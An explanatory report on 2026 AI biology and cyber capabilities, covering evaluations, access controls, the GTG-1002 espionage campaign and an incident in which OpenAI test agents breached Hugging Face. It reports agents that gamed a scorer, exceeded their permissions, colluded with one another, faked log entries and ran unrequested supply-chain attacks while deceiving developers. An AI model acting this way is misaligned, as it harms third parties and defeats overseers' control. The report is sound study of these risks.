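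This division is breaking down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. On most of OpenAI's computational tests, its latest models matched or outperformed specialised models, though they were clearly weaker at predicting the structure of a complete protein. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five of their targets.

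The laboratory result depended more on specialised tools than the title suggests, because such tools helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. A protein that attaches to a target is also still far from being a drug, let alone a weapon. But general-purpose models change who can do the work. OpenAI points out that using and coordinating specialised models requires substantial expertise, whereas a researcher can tell a general-purpose model in plain words what shape a protein should have and where it should attach. A chemist or a doctor could then attempt a kind of design that used to require a computational biologist. This sort of help strengthens the one stage where a scientist is weak.

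### Vetting scientists

Refusing to answer detailed questions about a dangerous pathogen usually does society little harm when the person asking has no training, but a virologist may need the answer to develop a vaccine. SecureBio's refusal test, BioTIER, therefore checks whether a model both refuses hazardous questions and answers harmless ones.

OpenAI has responded by giving approved organisations a more permissive model, GPT-Rosalind-6. This is a form of the managed access that Guerra of RAND recommends. According to Infobae, an organisation must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use, and control over who has access. Government bodies apply through a separate route for approved uses in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. Customers must also have a qualified person review the model's results before using them in experiments, publications or important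 decisions. The model still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

The permissive model refused fewer questions about biological risk than GPT-6 Astra but more than its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which refused only 1.8%. OpenAI seems to have become more cautious as the models became more capable. For example, by OpenAI's own measurement, the success rate on tasks contributed by working scientists rose from 44.0% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to 61.3% for the permissive model.

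Vetting organisations keeps out impostors and people with no scientific position. It does much less to stop an employee of a respected laboratory who plans to cause harm. The requirement for human review might catch such a person, but only if the reviewer is someone else who understands the work well enough to be suspicious.

### Anthropic's five cases

In a September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described five cases of scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons. The company acted even though it could not determine what the scientists intended.

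"Could have supported" is a judgement about the work, and a company can often make it from the conversations alone, but intent is much harder to judge. A researcher who studies how a pathogen spreads may ask the same questions as one who wants to spread it, and both will probably describe their purpose as defensive. An AI company usually can't get the evidence that might show intent, such as purchases, private messages or what colleagues have noticed.

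Even good detection can leave a company unsure which users are dangerous, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100,000 biologists use a model and ten of them plan harm. An automatic monitor flags nine of the ten, along with 1% of the others, or about 1,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in 100 flagged people is dangerous. Investigators then examine every flagged case and clear 95% of the innocent people but none of the nine. About 50 innocent scientists and nine dangerous ones remain, so roughly 85% of those still under suspicion are innocent.

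A company might reasonably suspend all 59. Fifty people would lose a useful product, but that is a small harm compared with an epidemic. However, suspending someone only helps to the extent that they can't get the same assistance elsewhere. Reporting someone to an employer or the police could ruin their career if the accusation were false, so it makes sense to require more evidence for reporting a person than for suspending an account.

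Five cases are also weak evidence of how common such use is. The number depends on how many scientists use Claude, what Anthropic looks for and how much it misses. A company that monitors carefully will find more cases than one that hardly looks, so the report is not evidence that Claude attracts more dangerous users than other models do.

These measures all depend on the company running the model on its own servers, where it can see requests and suspend accounts. A trained scientist who loses access to Claude may be able to continue with one of the open-weight models that RAND tested, which are nearly as capable and monitored by nobody. The remaining controls are outside the model, such as the checks on DNA orders that SecureBio's test was about, and they work the same way whichever model a person has used.

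## Tests of cyberattack capability from Claude Mythos Preview to GPT-6.2

An attack on a computer network usually has several stages. The intruder first finds out which machines and programs the target uses, then gets into one of them, for example through a software flaw or a stolen password. From there they move to other machines and take over more powerful accounts, until they can steal, change or shut down what they came for. Throughout the attack, they have to avoid being noticed by anyone watching the network.

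Tests of AI models cover different parts of this sequence. Some measure whether a model can find a flaw that nobody has pointed out to it, and others measure whether it can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. The tests closest to a real attack use a cyber range, a simulated network where a model can attempt the whole sequence without harming anyone. A model that writes excellent exploits can still fail on a range, because it also has to keep track of many systems, decide where to go next and recover from its mistakes.

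GPT-4 was poor at writing exploits in 2023. In 2026, models first finished an undefended cyber range and later finished a much harder one in every completed run. The same year, OpenAI raised its cyber rating for its leading models from High to Critical.

### Claude Mythos Preview on the British ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built a test called The Last Ones that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

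The three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps behind the average of 22. The seven unfinished runs therefore averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the new model's lead came from the runs it finished.

Small gains at every step multiply, as in the made-up five-stage project. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at all 32 steps and a single failure ends the run. It has to succeed 96.3% of the time at each step to finish 30% of its runs, and 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. In real runs, a model can try again and some steps are much harder than others, but this multiplication is one reason why results on ranges can improve suddenly.

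AISI soon tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. This was twice the first version's success rate, but ten attempts are too few to establish an improvement. The 95% Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for a success rate, runs from about 11% to 60% for the first version and overlaps with the later version's interval of 31% to 83%. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

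AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement. It focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the first version could not complete the range, while the later one did so in three of ten attempts. However, the first version got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

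Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended network. They have no defenders who respond to an attack, they lack common security tools, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network. An intruder that sets off many alarms could complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones but be locked out of a real company's network after five. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access.

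The results may also understate what the model can do. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could let the model run past it.

### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

AISI also uses a larger set of separate tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

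AISI tracks progress by estimating how long each task would take a human expert, then finding the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the task length for the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

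The length of the tasks that models can complete would grow about 2.8-fold a year if it doubled every eight months, and almost sixfold if it doubled every 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, it would reach eight hours after about 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task that AISI imposes so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can complete.

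The estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten security professionals for comparison, estimated that offensive cyber capability has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

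The agreement between the three estimates suggests that the arithmetic is right, but it is weaker evidence of what they mean for real attacks, because all three use the same basic method. If tasks with a clear goal and no defenders are systematically easier for models than real intrusions, all three estimates will share that error.

### From High to Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI launched the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It gave the same rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model until September. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported that Sol could find flaws and produce pieces of exploits but could not carry out whole attacks on hardened targets unaided. For example, Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working exploit. OpenAI also cautioned that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use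 a model or combine it with other tools.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI could not rule out this rating in August and confirmed it on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), two days before it began releasing the model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A perfect score on known flaws might partly reflect memory, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. These flaws became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff in April, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. Astra again did much better than Sol. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit.

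Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working exploits. In the browser, it escaped the barrier meant to keep a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user's account and gained full control.

Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra independently, also found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its tests, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the success rates by difficulty.

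| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. On another of Irregular's tests, which requires a model to plan and carry out a whole attack, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

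It is debatable whether this evidence meets the wording of the Critical threshold, which refers to "many" hardened critical systems or new attack strategies. The expert tests that OpenAI described in its announcement involved one browser and one operating system, and Astra solved none of Irregular's elite challenges. But the threshold would be of little use if OpenAI applied it only after a model had broken into many critical systems. Calling Astra Critical was the cautious choice, and AISI's later tests supported it.

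### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find flaws, test how attackers could exploit them and help repair them. Only a small group of vetted customers could use it. OpenAI rated it Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

OpenAI's researchers had already applied the model to widely used software. In the Firefox browser, it helped them find 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, classified as high severity. It also showed that 30 known problems were worse than people had thought.

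The model found even more potential flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on many of the world's servers. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that the model flagged 2,308, reproduced about three quarters of them and helped develop working exploits for 948. The Indian Express reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced exploits for 166 with the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

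The Linux exploits let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. An outsider would still need another way in, so the exploits would help with a later stage of an attack. They seem to have been cheap, at about $1,300 per working exploit, based on the total search cost of $1.2 million reported in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

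The benchmark gains look more modest. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a remote target, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, so it already had most of the improvement over GPT-5.6 Cyber.

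On another test, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra refused all of them, even in a version for approved defenders. As with GPT-Rosalind-6's biology scores, this gap reflects differences in what OpenAI allows the two models to do and isn't evidence that they differ in ability.

Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tested the model on a mock power plant, giving it almost no information about the plant. The model told the industrial equipment apart from the ordinary computers and found two zero-days in engineering software. The test took place in a controlled laboratory, and causing a blackout would take much more than finding a flaw in such software. Still, seven months earlier, the first version of Mythos Preview had failed to get through even the ordinary computers on AISI's industrial range.

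### GPT-6.2 and the Zero Energy range

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI put on general sale on 17 November, is also rated Critical, as is the smaller and cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. On an OpenAI test that uses browser flaws from June to August 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 50.5% for Sol and 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), which also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra found unknown flaws in widely used systems during Irregular's tests. One of them could have let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. No model solved the 15 hardest challenges, in which the targets were fully protected.

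Mowshowitz thinks the evidence shows a moderate gain, because Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. He also points out that OpenAI has no level above Critical. A much more dangerous successor would therefore get the same rating.

On 1 December, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and a model has to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. AISI spent five months building it, with help from a security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route planted for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

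Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure problem cut one other run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%, but the two Astra models are clearly far better at this task than Sol.

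GPT-6.2 Astra's main advantage over GPT-6 Astra was efficiency. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

AISI also found that the models formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Zero Energy required some research, whereas a model could do well on The Last Ones by recognising known weaknesses and using them in the right order. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"* reports that AISI thought this behaviour supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

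Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several weaknesses in the test. The range had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. The network had no real users or cloud services, though most organisations now rely on the cloud. A configuration error also let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details.

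Because of that error, Zero Energy provides little evidence about whether the models could get into a hardened network from outside. Like the result on The Last Ones, it mainly shows what they can do once they have some access. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version. It tested how well the models carry out an attack themselves and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker (uplift).

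Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also did not think it showed that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The simulation had no defenders, but this limitation matters little for an organisation with old software and nobody watching its network at night.

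### Who may use these abilities

AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had used a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections.

In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release. OpenAI instead sells its Critical models widely but limits what most customers can do with them through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak's two levels of special access.

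| Access | Who has it | Permitted cyber work |
|---|---|---|
| General | Ordinary customers | Defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws; the model refuses more advanced requests, such as writing an exploit to demonstrate a flaw |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Finding flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to incidents and checking repairs |
| Daybreak Red | A smaller, separately approved group | Authorised research and security testing with specialised models such as GPT-6 Cyber, including work on exploits |

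Refusal training, classifiers and later checks for misuse support these limits. In tests with jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The classifiers and later checks matter because an attacker who can try many times might still get past a model that fails to refuse 8.5% of the time.

Customers with Daybreak Red access face fewer refusals but closer supervision. OpenAI does not try to block every risky request from them, because that would also block legitimate work. It monitors whether the model's actions stay within what the customer is authorized to do, and by default customers can connect only from approved network addresses. Customers who do not let OpenAI keep their data generally have to accept automated checks of encrypted records, which stay in the customer's own storage for 30 days,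 according to IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd*.

Both GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, so OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests. At launch, it planned to reduce refusals of cybersecurity requests only for customers with Daybreak Red access. Infobae reports that, as a result, the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity tasks.

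### The dispute over release

Cyber skills are dual-use, so defenders want these models too. Even a working exploit is useful to them, because it is the most convincing proof that a flaw matters. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, said that GPT-6 Cyber found serious flaws in the browser even after several generations of leading models had helped to harden it.

Attackers benefit from the delay between a repair's release and its installation. Suppose a company installs each repair 14 days after its release. If attackers need ten days to work out the flaw and write an exploit, the company is exposed for four days. If a model cuts that to one day, the company is exposed for 13 days, even though it installs repairs as quickly as before. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. That is hard for a hospital that can't simply restart its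 systems, and impossible for old equipment that no longer receives updates.

Developers also have to write the repairs before anyone can install them. OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical Linux findings with proposed repairs by the time it announced GPT-6 Cyber. ETV Bharat reports that work on some Linux repairs was still under way. The Vanguard USA relays a report that the developers had already repaired all the flaws the model found, but ETV Bharat's account fits the number of disclosures better. OpenAI considers automatic repair "essential" given how fast models now find flaws.

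Evidence on whether defenders are keeping up with attackers is mixed. Google's threat researchers reported in October that the number of software flaws disclosed each month had more than doubled since the start of the year, and that the number attackers exploited was rising similarly. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, was cautiously hopeful in November, writing that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". They can both be right, because Torvalds was describing one unusually well-maintained project and Google was describing the whole software industry.

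By August, many defenders were complaining that leading models refused their requests too often. These complaints were part of the background to GPT-5.6 Cyber, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) explains. Some researchers say that even Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

The strength of this complaint depends on how capable open-weight models are. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged six to ten months behind the leading models in cyber capability, and that the lag had since shrunk. It thinks that in 2027 open-weight models might match the abilities it saw on Zero Energy, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Restricting access therefore delays attackers from getting these abilities but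 can't stop them permanently.

Giving vetted users access first seems a sensible way to use that time. Mozilla and the Linux developers can repair flaws for millions of people who never use the model. This works less well for software an organisation has written for itself, because no outside developer will search it for flaws. A small company with such software may not qualify for special access, and would then have to use a general model that refuses some of the tasks it needs done.

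### Why a Critical model is not automatically a cyberweapon

A Critical rating describes what a model could do with the right tools and access, not what it is for or what anyone has done with it. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's customers presumably use it for slides, spreadsheets, legal documents and similar work. A machine shop that could make gun parts is not a gun, and the model is likewise not a weapon when it is used for this work.

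Whether an exploit is a weapon depends on how it is used. When GPT-6 Cyber writes one so that Mozilla can confirm and repair a flaw, the exploit serves as evidence that the flaw is real. The same code becomes part of a cyberweapon if someone uses it to break into other people's computers. A model that carries out such a break-in itself functions as a cyberweapon during the attack, whatever its rating.

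A model with a lower rating can still do harm. The OpenAI models involved in several unauthorised break-ins in the summer of 2026 belonged to the GPT-5.6 generation, which the company had rated only High.

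## Two attacks on real networks carried out by AI agents

In September 2025, Anthropic detected people using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Ten months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without being told to. In both cases, AI agents did most of the work of attacking real networks whose owners had not agreed to a test. Different safeguards could have stopped each attack, because people directed only the first.

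### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the first attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group's aim was espionage, so it wanted to copy data unnoticed and had no reason to damage anything.

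The operators ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, inside a program that could direct several copies of it at once. They picked the targets and gave the model a false purpose for the work. Claude then scouted the networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by likely intelligence value. People stepped in mainly to approve moves between stages, such as from scouting to breaking in, and to decide which data to take. Most of the hacking tools were standard open-source programs for security testing.

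Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It does not explain exactly how it calculated this, but it gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time was therefore at most about 14% in either example, which is consistent with the estimate. But the operators mattered more than this suggests, because they had built the program and the attacks could not go ahead without their approval.

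The estimate is more useful as a guide to scale. If people would otherwise have done all the work, and now do only 10 to 20% of it, the same team can attack five to ten times as many organisations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle has probably shrunk since 2025, given that newer models have completed much harder attacks in AISI's simulations without anyone checking their work along the way.

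The group's sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks. The bans stopped the group from using Claude but may not have ended the intrusions, because Anthropic found signs that the group had already handed its access to some networks to other teams.

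### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Anthropic published no technical indicators, such as the network addresses the attackers used. Security companies that report an attack usually publish these so that other defenders can look for the same intruders. Anthropic also did not name the victims or give its evidence for blaming China.

Several security researchers objected to the report. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, complained that it contained nothing defenders could act on. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Other critics compared the campaign to the automated hacking tools people have used for decades.

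Anthropic's report only partly addresses the complaint about missing evidence. It states that the company shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. This may have been enough to help the victims, and naming them publicly could have harmed them. But these disclosures do not let outsiders check the attribution or the estimate of 80 to 90%.

The day after its announcement, Anthropic also corrected its figure for the speed of the attack from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The company treats the speed as proof that Claude was working autonomously. Several requests per second is too fast for a person typing, but an ordinary script can send them that quickly, so the speed alone doesn't show how much of the thinking Claude did.

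Tentler's objection is weaker now that independent tests have shown that models can carry out long attacks by themselves. Those tests used newer models, so they make Anthropic's account plausible but don't confirm it. It seems reasonable to accept that the campaign happened and to treat the attribution and the percentage as the company's own claims.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the second attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July and announced this the next day.

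OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards to run ExploitGym, the test of whether a model can exploit a specified flaw. It had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

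The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging platform. Copies of Sol put some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. After Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and took control of a group of research computers there. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July.

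### What the agents were trying to achieve

The agents were trying to pass their test. To complete an ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a program in a particular way and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. Some of the programs can't be broken into in that way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

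Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. They therefore looked for a way to deceive it, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted them days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

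OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking online for solutions to their tasks, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have been enough to prevent it, because many agents already had the answers and were trying to use them without being caught.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. One hesitated because the attack would cause unauthorised harm to real systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Some refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. According to METR, they did so because they believed the shared research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks,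 and it thinks this habit spread to tasks where they were supposed to work alone.

The investigation gave outsiders far more evidence than they had about GTG-1002. METR and Redwood's researchers read the message board and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning. But they had only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, which excluded the earlier training and the later break-in on its own network. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material because there was so much of it, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that Sol may have misled them. At least 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked, though all the fakes the researchers found were small tests.

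OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and the internet. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made that estimate, but even a less sensitive monitor might have detected 70,000 messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated.

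### The British simulation

AISI had a similar problem that summer. In 122 test runs with seven models, it found agents taking "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install.

In September 2026, AISI published the results of a simulation in which it could safely observe such behaviour. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with the cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of its runs, Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts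 to argue against accurate security reviews.

These completion rates depend on both how often a model attempts an attack and how often it succeeds. If Astra and Sol had each attempted an attack in 40% of their runs, for example, Astra would have succeeded in 73% of its attempts to reach 29.2%, and Sol in about 16% to reach 6.3%, so the whole difference would come from ability. AISI reports that Astra also carried out unsanctioned activities more often, so ability is probably not the whole explanation, but the completion rates alone aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

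After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were part of the test, Astra completed attacks on outside targets only occasionally, which also qualifies the headline that it ignored its instructions. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, but this is an improvement only if the model waits for a real answer. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic.

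According to AISI, the main limitation is that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation, attacking more freely because it thinks nothing is real or less freely because it thinks someone is watching. The classifiers are also meant to block this behaviour in normal use. In a test after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often Astra would attack someone while working for an ordinary customer, but it shows that OpenAI needs those safeguards in its internal tests as well.

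### Capability, intent and effect

Capability is what a model can do, intent is what someone wants to happen, and effect is what actually happens. AISI's cyber ranges and OpenAI's Critical rating concern only capability, so they can't show whether anyone will attack a hospital or how much damage an attack would do.

In GTG-1002, operators with hostile intent relied on Claude for much of their capability. No person intended the attack on Hugging Face. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The agents were pursuing a goal other than harming Hugging Face, though many carried on after recognising that they had no permission. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

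The attack was harmful even though the agents carried it out only to cheat on a test. Hugging Face had an intruder on its servers with stolen login details, and its security team had to respond as if the intruder were a criminal because it could not have known the reason for the attack at the time.

Intent matters more when choosing safeguards. Vetting customers and banning accounts can work against people like the operators of GTG-1002. Those safeguards would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents' only customer was OpenAI. Preventing that attack required stronger isolation, monitoring, and training to make a model stop when a task is impossible. These measures would not have stopped GTG-1002, because its operators were supposed to have internet access and wanted the attack to continue.

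In late November 2026, an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions forced it to take some services offline, although it continued to pay benefits and pensions. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The government has not named the attackers or the tools, so nobody outside the investigation can judge how much AI contributed. The NCSC says recent attackers using AI agents have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, and that the agents made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

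### Were these cyberweapons?

Both cases involved cyberweapons, if the term is defined broadly as software used to break into, disrupt or destroy computer systems. The operators of GTG-1002 combined Claude with hacking tools and used them against chosen targets. OpenAI's agents wrote exploits and used them against Hugging Face, and these worked the same way a criminal's exploits would have.

Thomas Rid and Peter McBurney defined a cyberweapon more narrowly in their 2012 article *Cyber-Weapons*, as computer code used, or designed to be used, with the aim of threatening or causing physical, functional or mental harm. GTG-1002 is a doubtful case under this definition, because its operators wanted to copy information and leave the systems running. The Hugging Face attack does not qualify, whatever damage it did, because neither OpenAI nor the agents aimed to cause harm.

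The narrower definition is better for classifying the Hugging Face attack, but it would be a bad guide to what companies should prevent. A developer that looked only for weapons would have had no reason to worry about an agent trying to pass a test.

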